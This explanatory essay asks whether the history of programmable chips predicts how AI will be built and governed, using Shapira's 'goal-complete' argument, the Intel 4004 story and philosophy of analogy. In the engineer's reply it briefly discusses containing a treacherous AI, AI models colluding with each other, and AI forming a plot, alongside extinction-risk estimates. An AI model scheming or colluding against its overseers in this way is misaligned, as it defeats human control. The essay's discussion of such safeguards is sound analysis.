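# What the history of computing can tell us about how AI will be built and governed

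## How computing history is used to predict AI

People often use the history of computing to predict how companies will build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how governments will regulate them. They draw analogies with the programmable chips that replaced fixed circuits, the specialised chips that later took over some of that work, the safety devices in household appliances, and the controls that states once placed on computers and encryption. Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other.

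An argument that uses computing history to predict AI starts from a source case, which is a past technology or episode, and draws a conclusion about a target, which is future AI or the rules for it. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) compares an electric circuit, the target, to a plumbing system, the source. Reasoning from the plumbing to the circuit yields a supposed fact about circuits, which anyone can test by building a circuit and measuring it. Predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet can't be tested this way until those systems exist.

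### From programmable chips to goal-complete AI

In December 2023, Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, published *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post compares the coming development of AI to the spread of programmable chips. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means an AI with the mental range of a human being, though IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts do not agree on a definition.

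In the early 1970s, the maker of an arcade game designed a circuit of logic gates (the elementary switches of digital electronics) for that game alone, so a new game needed a new board. A general processor, such as a laptop's CPU, carries out instructions stored in memory and can be given a new task by changing the program. A microcontroller is a small, cheap programmable computer on one chip, which a manufacturer builds into a product to run one fixed program. Both kinds of chip are Turing-complete, which means that, given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any computer can. The term is named after Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a universal machine that could imitate any other machine of its type when given a description of it.

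Shapira coined "goal-complete" to match. A goal-complete AI takes any goal as input and acts effectively towards it, much as a universal machine takes any program and runs it. With the steps written out, his argument goes like this:

1. Video games, spreadsheets and oven timers are all, underneath, ways of carrying out information-processing instructions.
2. A Turing-complete chip can carry out any such instructions once it has the program.
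3. Manufacturers did in fact abandon fixed circuits for programmable chips almost everywhere, even in products too simple to need them.
4. The things people want from AI are all, underneath, ways of steering the future towards some desired outcome.
5. A goal-complete AI could steer towards any outcome once it has the goal.
6. Existing tools steer the future clumsily, just as the tools before computers processed information clumsily.

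Conclusion: AI will converge on goal-complete systems.

Shapira is impressed by how far the shift to programmable chips went in the historical record in premise 3. *Breakout*, Atari's 1976 game of bat, ball and bricks, does not need a universal machine, yet games that simple also ended up on programmable chips. Like the guidance computer of the Apollo moon lander, an electric toothbrush now runs a particular program on a general chip. Shapira also quotes the essayist Gwern's observation that it is difficult to write a useful system that does not turn out to be Turing-complete by accident. One example is CSS, the language that sets the fonts and colours of web pages.

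Shapira concludes from this that someone who understood computation could have looked at a *Breakout* board in 1976 and known that it was not representative of what was coming. The evidence was better, though still imperfect, by the time *Pac-Man* reached the arcades. He places GPT-4, OpenAI's language model and the leading one when he wrote, at a similar stage. He compares the objection that language models can only answer questions resembling their training data to the objection that nobody can play *Doom* inside *Breakout*. He considers both objections true but unhelpful for predicting the next few decades.

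The chip analogy matters a good deal to his view of AI risk. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (2024) he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at roughly 50%, and in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026) he still defended the claim that AI will probably drive humanity extinct. He described the analogy as a deep source of his intuition about where AI is heading, but the post also says that AI will "inevitably" converge. The first uses the analogy to suggest an idea, and the second uses it to justify a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes these two roles, while allowing that they are not entirely separable.

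### What "goal-complete" means

Goal-completeness has a looser definition than Turing-completeness, which has an exact one. One reader of the post challenged goal-completeness using the no-free-lunch theorem, a result in the mathematics of optimisation. Under this theorem, if every possible function that assigns scores to the members of a finite set is equally likely, no method of searching for high scores beats blind search on average. If a goal is such a function, most goals specify where every atom in the universe should be ("atom 1 here, atom 2 there"), and averaged over all goals, a superintelligence does no better than a machine that acts at random.

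Another reader replied that goals in our world are not picked at random. Shapira answered that the same pedantry would rule out Turing-completeness, since most Turing machines print enormous near-random strings that no computer on earth could produce. But when faced with the example of a program that tries random actions forever and so eventually reaches every goal, he conceded that a system that steers too slowly or too weakly is a degenerate case of the concept. His definition therefore depends mostly on the word "effectively", and effectiveness, unlike Turing-completeness, comes in degrees.

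The economist Robin Hanson raises a related doubt in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* (2024), Shapira's annotated transcript of their debate. He grants Shapira a system with "goal generality" but asks why skill at reaching goals is anything more than a summary of our overall capacities. Shapira answers that this skill is a separate dimension, which engineers could push far past the human level, as they did with the speed of transport.

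*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another LessWrong post, draws on Turing as Shapira does. It uses Turing-completeness to argue that all general intelligences plausibly share a single underlying principle. A commenter pointed out that the bar for Turing-completeness is extremely low, since a computer with only one type of instruction can meet it, and that there is no higher bar beyond it. If thinking works the same way, generality arrives early and requires little machinery, and there may be no sharp threshold left for AI to cross.

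### The engineer's reply

Under Shapira's post a commenter who had worked on everything from microcontrollers to AI accelerators (chips for the calculations that AI models need) objected that the argument hid an assumption about why programmable chips had won. The reply turns on control authority, the power of a component to cause consequences without a further check. The engineer's own examples run from steering a bus to approving expenses. In steps:

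1. Programmable chips became standard because logic gates are cheap and reliable, so a chip that does many unnecessary computations still does its job.
2. Had microcontrollers been unreliable, engineers would not have used them this way.
3. Current AI is unreliable even without goals, and the usual case for fearing goal-directed AI assumes that it is unreliable too, especially after it has run for a while.
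4. Unreliability of this sort shows up immediately, in prototypes and product tests.

Conclusion: engineers will not give AI control authority in important products until it is measurably more reliable.

Where AI does get some authority, the engineer expected a backstop, an independent device or rule that limits the harm when the main controller fails. The engineer's model was a tankless water heater, in which a microcontroller switches the heating element. Because the microcontroller could fail with the heat on, the designer added a thermal fuse. Similarly, a factory can bolt a robotic arm to a fixed mount, so that even a malicious AI can affect only what the arm can reach. The engineer had also worked on an autonomous car in which a microcontroller ended the AI model's authority under certain conditions. Designing around a treacherous AI is feasible if the designer can guarantee that other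 AI models won't collude with it, but otherwise requires cruder physical limits. All of this comes from one anonymous engineer's working experience, which is some evidence but does not establish what the profession as a whole thinks.

Shapira wrote that a microcontroller and a fixed circuit owe their reliability to the same electronic components, and that the move from one to the other did not change that. He was fairly sure a heater with a simpler circuit would also have had a fuse. Programmability may even have improved reliability, because correct software is often easier to produce than a correct circuit, and software can monitor and repair itself. He guessed that Google's search engine would keep running for a week with every employee on holiday and several data centres down. So wherever narrow AI is reliable, as in programs that play Go or drive cars, he expected a goal-complete AI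 to be at least as reliable.

The engineer again used gates as the example. Designers can combine so many of them because each one almost never fails. With worse parts, designers would use fewer, as they did in the days of analogue electronics. The AI that people fear has two features that a careful designer would leave out. It has far more computing power than its task needs, and it can carry thoughts over from one moment to the next. A common design for self-driving software instead judges the road frame by frame and passes on only a few structured facts, such as the estimated speed of the car ahead, so the software has no spare memory in which to form a plot. The engineer argued that adding the two features would make the system impossible to debug.

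Shapira conceded that the analogy with chips would fail if a component specific to goal-complete AI turned out to be unreliable, but he saw no reason to expect such a component. When asked whether people would let an opaque, humanlike model drive a bus as long as it crashed less often than human drivers, he said they would, because it would also outperform the narrower AIs.

Shapira and the engineer disagree little about the past. Both cite the microwave oven, and both accept that a microcontroller now runs it. Shapira takes the oven as a sign that general machinery displaces special machinery wherever the task is of the right kind. The engineer argues that general machinery got into the oven only after it had become dependable enough to control the heat unsupervised. The same appliance therefore supports a forecast that general AI will spread everywhere and a forecast that engineers will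 keep it away from the controls. Choosing between these forecasts requires a judgment about why microcontrollers came to run ovens and whether the same cause operates in AI.

### General models, specialised models and agents

Drawing on experience with hardware, the engineer also predicted that product designers would cut general AI models down to narrow ones. A Raspberry Pi, a complete miniature computer that runs Linux, costs about $5, yet on a number of products the engineer's teams used a microcontroller wherever they could, because it was simpler and more reliable (and $3 cheaper).

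A general model is an AI model trained to handle a wide range of tasks. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples of what one such system can do. A specialised model handles a narrow range, and developers can train one from scratch or derive it from a general model. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on examples of the chosen task, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In distillation, they train a second, usually smaller model to reproduce the outputs of the first. The engineer proposed distilling the model, restricting its inputs and freezing its weights so that it would learn nothing new once in service.

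According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), the general abilities of AI increasingly improve through techniques applied after the initial training, such as refining models for specific tasks. Developers may therefore specialise a model to improve a general system, as well as to make the model safer or cheaper.

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it pursue a task over many steps, for instance by running programs or sending messages and then reacting to the results. *A decade of lurking, a month of posting*, a retrospective by a LessWrong writer, notes that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, while a single developer can write the short script that chains calls to the model together. It attributes most of the agency to the script. The same writer's earlier post *Steering systems*, which Shapira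 names as an inspiration, says that existing systems steer very well inside a restricted domain. The chess program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman at bringing about checkmate, but only on a chessboard. Shapira's goal-complete AI would steer the physical world as Stockfish steers a chess game, toward a goal supplied from outside, the way a program is supplied to a chip.

### Four kinds of prediction

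Shapira predicts which AI systems will exist, while the engineer predicts what a manufacturer will let them do, so both could be right. Arguments from computing history conflate at least four kinds of prediction.

Some predictions are about the chips AI runs on. These can be general processors or specialised ones, which do a narrow class of calculations faster or with less power. An AI with general intelligence need not use general processors. Shapira mentioned chips that only mine Bitcoin, and added that a goal-complete AI would often solve problems by designing hardware of that sort.

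Other predictions are about whether developers will serve every purpose with one general model or maintain many specialised ones. Shapira's forecast of convergence is one of these. When the engineer brought up distillation, Shapira readily agreed that people would sometimes use a narrower AI to save money. The engineer replied that the point was competent engineering, not money.

That answer concerns authority, the third kind. A company may use a very general model to draft its reports and still not let it pay an invoice. How capable a model to use and how much to let it do unchecked are separate decisions, often made by different people.

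The last kind is about regulation. Shapira wants governments or developers to halt AI development, and made the case in *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value* (2024). The engineer thought a pause was unnecessary as long as goal-complete systems had no authority. Within a few comments, their disagreement about water heaters and fuses had become one about policy, although neither had offered a past case of regulation.

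The four can vary independently, even in a single city bus. A developer could train a general model on specialised processors, distil it into a specialised model that only drives, and let that model steer the bus, with a microcontroller as a backup to stop it. A legislature could then write its rules for the general model, the bus, or neither.

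## When a past case is evidence about a new one

Philosophers have long studied disputes like the one over the microwave oven, mostly with examples from physics and biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument by analogy in three lines: the source is similar to the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

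This template is too loose, because almost anything fits it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour usually gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

Adding more similarities to an analogy doesn't strengthen it much. Properties don't come in countable units, so anyone can make the list longer. A laptop's CPU and a language model both use electricity, handle text and cost money, and many more similarities could be added. The person making the argument also chooses which properties to list, so they aren't a fair sample. Both problems undermine John Stuart Mill's 1843 proposal that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they share any other.

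### Similarities between cases and causes within them

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, compared two cases by listing their features in two columns, with matching features side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her method with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants. Earth goes in the left column and Mars in the right. Both orbit the sun, have moons and turn on an axis. Hesse called these matches horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect facts within a column, such as any link between Earth's having a moon and its supporting life. Reid knew of several horizontal relations but almost nothing about the vertical ones, so he couldn't tell whether the similarities had anything to do with life.

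Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the past case (the source) and the new one (the target) must share some observable properties. Second, the relations among the source's own properties must be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack an essential property or cause of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. The comparison failed the third condition when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows.

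These conditions are probably too strict as general rules. Mathematicians often reason by analogy without any observable properties to compare. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew of no cause connecting these features with attraction to points, but his argument was still a good reason to try the experiment. Forecasters of AI can't run the experiment yet, so the causal condition matters more for them. To use the fact that manufacturers abandoned fixed circuits as evidence about AI, they need to explain why the manufacturers did so.

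Three more terms come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is everything known about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The table below applies these terms to the comparison in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, using points that Shapira and the engineer raised there.

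| | Programmable chips (source) | Goal-complete AI (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device for many tasks | The user changes the program | The user changes the goal | Similarity |
| Definition | Exact | A matter of degree ("effectively") | Difference |
| Reliability when designers chose it | Logic gates almost never failed | AI in 2023 failed often, on the engineer's account | Difference |
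| Tracing a fault | Engineers can debug the program | The engineer expects debugging to be impossible; Shapira disputes the design assumed | Disputed |
| Cost of generality the task doesn't need | Small, because gates are cheap | Shapira expects such an AI to run on a laptop eventually | Unknown |
| Unreliable part found only in the general version | None that stopped adoption | Shapira sees no reason to expect one | Unknown |
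| What the industry did | Dropped fixed circuits almost everywhere | Converges on goal-complete systems | The prediction |

The table has more differences than similarities, but neither count shows whether the past case is evidence about the new one. The difference in reliability could also shrink, because chips were already dependable when they spread, while the engineer was describing AI as it stood in 2023.

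### Which differences matter

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, starts from the vertical relations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account, a good argument meets two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the source, to the feature that the arguer wants to carry over. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means above all that no known difference breaks it.

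One of Bartha's examples is from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would take the proof about rectangles, list the concepts and assumptions it uses, and ask whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. He would ignore differences between rectangles and boxes that don't affect the proof.

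English courts reason similarly. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after finding a dead snail in her ginger beer, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is physically more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the difference that mattered was the chance to inspect. Courts, unlike forecasters, also follow past cases because people need to be able to predict how courts will rule, so a precedent can bind a judge without being evidence of what legislators will do about a new technology.

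The argument about chips has a gap under Bartha's first condition, because Shapira and the engineer give different reasons why programmable chips won. Shapira holds that they won because they can carry out any computation. If so, the difference in reliability shown in the table hardly matters to the analogy. The engineer holds that they won because gates were cheap and dependable, in which case AI's unreliability defeats the analogy.

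An argument that passes both tests has only what philosophers call prima facie plausibility, which means that its conclusion deserves investigation. The tests don't measure how plausible the conclusion is. Such an argument can give engineers a reason to take goal-complete AI seriously, but it falls well short of showing that AI will "inevitably" converge on it. Bartha's conditions may also be too vague or too permissive, since someone who knows little about the new case will know of few differences that could break the connection.

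John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the search for conditions of this sort is a mistake. He thinks facts about the subject matter justify each inference, rather than a formal rule. When Galileo turned his telescope on the moon, he saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain tops before the land below them, so he concluded that the moon has mountains, and he estimated their height. The inference worked because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. Norton calls a uniformity like this "the fact of analogy", and whether this one holds is a question for optics. Bartha (2020) agrees with him that no single formal schema covers all analogical reasoning.

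Applied to chips, Norton's view replaces the question of how similar chips and AI are with a question about industry. The fact of analogy might be that manufacturers prefer a general device to a special one whenever the general device is cheap and dependable enough. Someone would then have to show that this is true and that it covers AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weakness of Norton's approach is that it gives little guidance when the uniformity is unclear or is itself in dispute. This is usually the case with forecasts about AI.

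A more demanding standard would require the conclusion to follow logically from the comparison. If a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all six have the same value. With a complete list of what decides whether a general device displaces special ones, a forecaster could compare chips and AI item by item, but nobody has such a list. Drug researchers don't have an equivalent list for their compounds either. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. This weak analogy was enough for him because he could test it, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

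### How far an analogy should move a forecast

None of these accounts produces a number. A simple piece of probability does, provided the forecaster is willing to supply the inputs. Let H be the prediction, and let M be the claim that a shared mechanism governs both cases, meaning that a cause which produced the outcome in the source also operates in the target. Then:

P(H) = P(M) × P(H|M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(H|not M)

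P(H|M) is the probability of the prediction if M is true, and P(H|not M) is its probability if M is false.

In this example, H is Shapira's convergence and the numbers are only illustrative. Before hearing about chips, a forecaster puts H at 50%. She then decides there is a 30% chance that whatever drove manufacturers to programmable chips also drives AI developers. She thinks convergence is 90% likely if it does, and still 50% likely if it doesn't. Her new estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62, so the analogy raises her estimate from 50% to 62%.

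The 12-point gain is P(M) times the gap between the two conditional probabilities, 0.3 × 0.4. If the engineer persuades her that M has only a 10% chance, her forecast drops to 54%. It stays above 50% because weakening the analogy removes a reason to expect the outcome but gives no reason against it. But the engineer also has a direct argument that designers will prefer narrow models. If that lowers P(H|not M) from 0.5 to 0.3, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36%. "Inevitably" would be a fair description only if P(M) and P(H|M) were both close to 1, or if convergence were nearly certain for other reasons.

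In Bayesian reasoning, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than background knowledge alone did. The forecaster already knew that microwave ovens contain microcontrollers, so she moved from 50% to 62% without learning anything new about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious obstacle to the idea that analogies can confirm hypotheses, and describes ways around it. An analogy may help set the initial probability of a new hypothesis, before any evidence comes in. Or a forecaster may revise an initial probability after thinking harder, though there is no rule for how far to revise it. Either way, 62% is a considered starting point, which she could update on new evidence, such as a discovery about why oven makers made the switch.

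Suppose Shapira now adds the electric toothbrush. This should change the forecast only slightly, because the toothbrush switched to a programmable chip for the same reasons as the oven, whatever those were. It is further evidence that the mechanism worked in household electronics, which the forecaster never doubted. She doubts whether it works in AI. If the toothbrush raises P(M) from 0.30 to 0.35, her forecast rises to 64%. If she instead treated the examples as separate and added 12 points for each, four of them would raise her forecast from 50% to 98%, which is more than the 90% she would give H if she were certain of M.

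An analogy that rests on a different mechanism provides stronger evidence. Suppose a second, independent mechanism also has a 30% chance of operating in AI, and convergence is 90% likely if either or both operate. The chance that at least one operates is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the forecast is about 70%.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists face a version of this problem with black holes, which nobody can experiment on. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. For the black holes astronomers can detect, this radiation would be millions of times colder than the cosmic microwave background, the glow left over from the early universe, which hides it. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying sound in a moving fluid instead. If water runs down a drain faster than sound travels through it, no sound from below can get back up.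 The drain then has a horizon for sound, as a black hole has one for light, and physicists call it a dumb hole. The equations for sound near that horizon can take the same form as Hawking's, and they predict matching radiation made of sound.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported finding this effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that can behave like a fluid. He inferred it from entanglement, a quantum correlation, between paired particles on the two sides of the horizon. The dispute is over what his result shows about black holes. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) distinguishes internally valid results, which are true of the system tested, from externally valid ones, which also bear on the wider class of systems that interest the experimenter. Ordinary experiments need external validity too. When geophysicists squeeze and heat iron in a diamond press to learn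 how Earth's core conducts heat, they need grounds for thinking that iron in the core behaves the same way.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that analogue experiments in a laboratory can provide evidence about black holes. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) quote their conditions in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*. Scientists need an adequate model of the laboratory system and another of the black hole. The two models must share a mathematical form, so that each term in one has a counterpart in the other. Scientists must be able to observe the laboratory system's behaviour but unable to observe the black hole's directly. They can then use what they observe in the laboratory to make a claim about the black hole.

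Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg add a physical argument, because shared mathematics is not enough on its own. Hawking's calculation has a known flaw, which is that radiation reaching a distant observer must have started near the horizon as waves too short for the theory he used. The calculation for dumb holes has the same flaw, since it involves sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the unknown physics of these very short waves makes almost no difference to the radiation. Philosophers call this a universality argument because it covers both black holes and fluids. Observing the effect in several quite different materials would be experimental evidence that the fine details don't matter.

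*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) expresses this reasoning in probabilities. X stands for the claim that very short waves do not significantly affect the radiation. Without X, or something else linking the two systems, the laboratory result does not change the probability that the black-hole model is adequate, even though the equations match perfectly. With X, the result raises that probability under three assumptions: X is neither certainly true nor certainly false, its truth makes both models more likely to be adequate, and the laboratory result is more likely if the laboratory model is adequate.

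Their X plays the same role as M in the forecaster's formula, and they find a similar limit on repetition. Success in a new medium always raises the model's probability, but the total gain can't exceed (1 − P(X)) multiplied by the gap between that probability with X and without it. With the illustrative figures for AI, the limit is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 points, which would raise 62% to at most 90%. In one set of their examples, three or four successful experiments produce nearly all of the possible gain. They also prove that, when X starts out more likely than not, the more confident physicists already were in the laboratory model, the less an experiment teaches them about the black hole. Superfluid helium-3, whose physics is less well understood, should therefore be more informative than a Bose–Einstein condensate, other things being equal.

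Crowther and colleagues reject the argument because it assumes that the model describes black holes adequately. Hawking's model combines quantum theory with curved spacetime, and nobody has tested directly whether that combination holds for a black hole. If it does, black holes radiate, so assuming that the model is adequate means assuming the conclusion. On their view, the laboratory work can support the claim that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, but it leaves open whether real black holes are among those things, which is what physicists wanted to know. They compare the case with a pendulum and an electrical circuit that obey equations of the same form. An experiment on the circuit can inform us about the pendulum because physicists can test pendulums directly to check that the equation fits them.

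The probabilistic version is not obviously circular, because it gives the black-hole model a probability rather than assuming it is true. But it needs a theoretical reason to think that X makes the model more likely. Dardashti and colleagues themselves say that the proof does not validate the method. The model might also fail for black holes for a reason unrelated to short waves, which more experiments on fluids would not reveal. The more likely such a failure is, the less the experiments can add. Defenders of the argument therefore need a theoretical reason to believe that the same uncertain assumption applies to both systems, while critics will accept only a check on the black hole itself.

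In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) agree that these experiments can provide confirmation, but see nothing new in the method because they treat the experiments as ordinary material analogies in Hesse's sense. Dardashti and colleagues had ruled out a material analogy because a condensate and a black hole share no physical property, only models of the same form.

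According to Crowther and colleagues, the obstacle is that physicists lack access to black holes, and this could change. If physicists one day detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, experiments on dumb holes could become ordinary experiments on black holes. AI forecasters also start without access to the systems they want to predict, but each time developers build a system closer to the target, forecasters can check whether the mechanism from the source case is at work in it.

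## Why programmable chips replaced fixed circuits

Shapira and the engineer agree that manufacturers gave up fixed circuits, but disagree about why. The designers of Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor (a general processor on a single chip), released in 1971, have described their reasons several times. They talk mostly about money and a shortage of chip designers, rather than the theory of computation.

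### Busicom's calculator order

In June 1969 three engineers from Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, arrived at Intel in California with a nearly finished design. Intel was less than a year old and mainly made memory chips. Busicom wanted a set of custom chips, with accounts of the number ranging from seven to twelve. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) says Busicom had in mind a chip that would do only what one calculator needed.

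The four designers of the 4004 remember it differently, and one of them, Masatoshi Shima, had worked on Busicom's original design. In their 1996 memoir, *history of 4004*, Faggin, Hoff and colleagues write that Busicom had been selling calculators since 1968 that took their steps from a program in read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the factory fixes permanently. The new chips were meant to run a range of machines, from desktop calculators to billing machines and cash registers. By this account, Busicom chose the more general of two programmable designs.

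Intel had assigned Ted Hoff to look after the visitors from Busicom, and he thought their design would cost too much. In the Computer History Museum's *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006), he recalled that the target was about $6 a chip, but the large packages the chips needed would cost about $5 each. Intel was also short of circuit designers. Robert Noyce, its president, remembered having four or five, while Mazor (1995), in *The History of the Microcomputer*, remembered two.

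Hoff proposed making a small general processor and programming it to behave like a calculator. Busicom had planned separate chips for the keyboard, the display and the printer. Hoff moved those jobs into programs stored in memory chips, which Intel knew how to make. His design used four chips, including the 4004 processor, which had about 2,300 transistors. In October 1969 Busicom's managers picked his design over their own engineers' version, which by then needed twelve chips. The contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the 4004. When Busicom asked for lower prices in 1971, Intel bargained for the right to sell the chip to others, and advertised it that November.

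Noyce and Hoff later wrote that the microprocessor's rapid acceptance "was in many ways predetermined". *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray 1997) disputes this, pointing out that they list alternatives on the same page, such as using computers to help design custom chips. One of Busicom's calculators is better evidence against them. Besides Intel, Busicom had hired Mostek, another American firm, and in 1970 it released a desktop calculator that ran on a single Mostek chip with hardwired logic, so a fixed circuit was good enough for at least one of its calculators. Hoff himself doubted that the 4004's generality was worth much to Busicom.

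### What made the general chip win

The general-purpose chip's biggest advantage was that many products could share the cost of designing it. Gordon Moore, who founded Intel with Noyce, said in a conference talk, *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* (1979), that the industry had a "crisis of product definition" in the mid-1960s. Engineers could put more and more of a system on one chip, but each addition meant that fewer other systems could use it. He remembered discussions of how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100.

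Programmable chips let many products share the cost of one design. If a chip costs D to design and m to manufacture, and customers buy N of them, the cost per chip is D/N + m. Suppose, with invented figures, that any chip costs $100,000 to design, and that a fixed chip costs $1 to make and a programmable one $2, because the programmable chip includes circuitry that a given product won't use. A company making 10,000 petrol pumps pays $10 + $1 = $11 for each fixed chip. If a hundred such companies share one programmable design, each pays 10 cents a chip for design and $2 for manufacture. Each company also spends $20,000 on writing a program, which adds $2 a pump and brings the total to $4.10. But a company selling a million identical calculators would pay $1.10 for each fixed chip and slightly over $2 for each programmable one.

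By this arithmetic, general chips are the better choice when there are many different products and each sells in modest numbers. Busicom's two contracts fit this pattern. Mostek supplied Busicom's Osaka factory, which made small business machines in high volume, while Intel supplied its Tokyo factory, which made scientific calculators and specialised office equipment. Mazor recalled that the microprocessor brought Intel thousands of customers, each with an application that might need only a few thousand chips. Memory chips, by contrast, went to a few large companies.

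Programs were also easier to change than circuits. Hoff's laboratory needed a machine to write programs into EPROMs, memory chips that engineers could program themselves instead of ordering them already programmed from the factory. His team built the first version from standard logic chips, and Intel then changed the EPROM's design. The second version used a 4004, and the team reprogrammed it for the new design in about a day.

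Falling prices made the general chip's unused circuitry matter less each year. The number of components on a chip roughly doubled annually in the 1960s, while the cost of making a chip, by Moore's account, hardly depended on its complexity. Each doubling therefore roughly halved the price of a gate. In 1996 the 4004's designers estimated that the functions of the whole Busicom chip set would by then fit in less than a tenth of a square millimetre and cost about half a cent to make.

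The prices customers paid fell too. Mazor quotes a price of less than $100 in quantity for Intel's first processors, and Hoff remembered $20 or $30 for the 4004. A customer could build a processor 10 to 100 times faster than the 4004 from about $100 of ordinary logic chips, so the 4004 suited jobs where speed hardly mattered, such as taxi meters, traffic lights and vending machines. In 1974 Texas Instruments announced the TMS1000, an early microcontroller that grew out of a single-chip calculator. It cost $2 in volume, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, and went into burglar alarms, garage door openers and toys. The trade publication EEJournal reports that Texas Instruments was making tens of millions a year by 1979, at $2 or $3 each. By the mid-1990s the industry was making a few billion microcontrollers a year, and the cheapest cost under $1.

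Electric motors show what can happen without such a fall in price. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. For $11.50, Hamilton-Beach offered a home motor that the owner could attach to various hand-worked appliances. A century later every appliance has its own motor, sized for the job. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference between motors and processors to performance per dollar, which rose exponentially for general processors and much more slowly for motors. The next general processor soon caught up with any specialised one. They therefore expected specialised processors to return once progress in general ones slowed.

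### Where reliability comes in

The engineer's explanation was that gates were cheap and reliable. The designers' accounts support the claim that gates were cheap, but the designers say little about reliability. This makes sense, because Intel would have made Busicom's custom chips from the same kind of transistors.

Reliability still mattered, because without it manufacturers could not have used so many gates. Suppose that a fixed circuit needs 200 transistors and a programmable chip 2,300, that failures are independent, and that one failure ruins the device. If each transistor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the product's life, about 2% of the fixed circuits will fail and about 20% of the programmable chips. No manufacturer would accept that for a cheaper design. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the failure rates are about 0.002% and 0.02%. The programmable chip is still about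 ten times more likely to fail, but hardly any customer will notice.

The 4004 had a reliability problem before production. In 1971 Federico Faggin, who led the chip's detailed design, found that some samples occasionally failed at high temperatures, then passed when he tested them again. He needed a few days to establish that stored data was being corrupted, and another week to trace the cause to electrical charge leaking from memory cells. Because the fault had a single physical cause, his change to the circuit design fixed it in every later chip.

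The engineer and Shapira were each partly right. Cheap, dependable gates were necessary, as the engineer argued, and their dependability gave designers little reason to prefer a fixed circuit, as Shapira argued. AI models don't consist of interchangeable parts with a known failure rate, so a company choosing between a general model and a specialised one can't assume that the two are equally dependable. It would have to measure how dependable each is on the job in question.

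### General chips with frozen programs

Arcade games moved from fixed circuits to programmable chips at about the same time as other products. In 1975 Midway used an Intel 8080, a more powerful successor to Intel's first processors, in *Gun Fight*. Atari still built *Breakout* from wired logic, with no program, in 1976. A well-informed person could have predicted the change that year by comparing the two games, without any theory of computation. *Pac-Man*, in 1980, ran on the Z80, made by Zilog, a company that Faggin and Shima had helped to found. By then Atari had also sold *Breakout* as a program on a cartridge for its home console.

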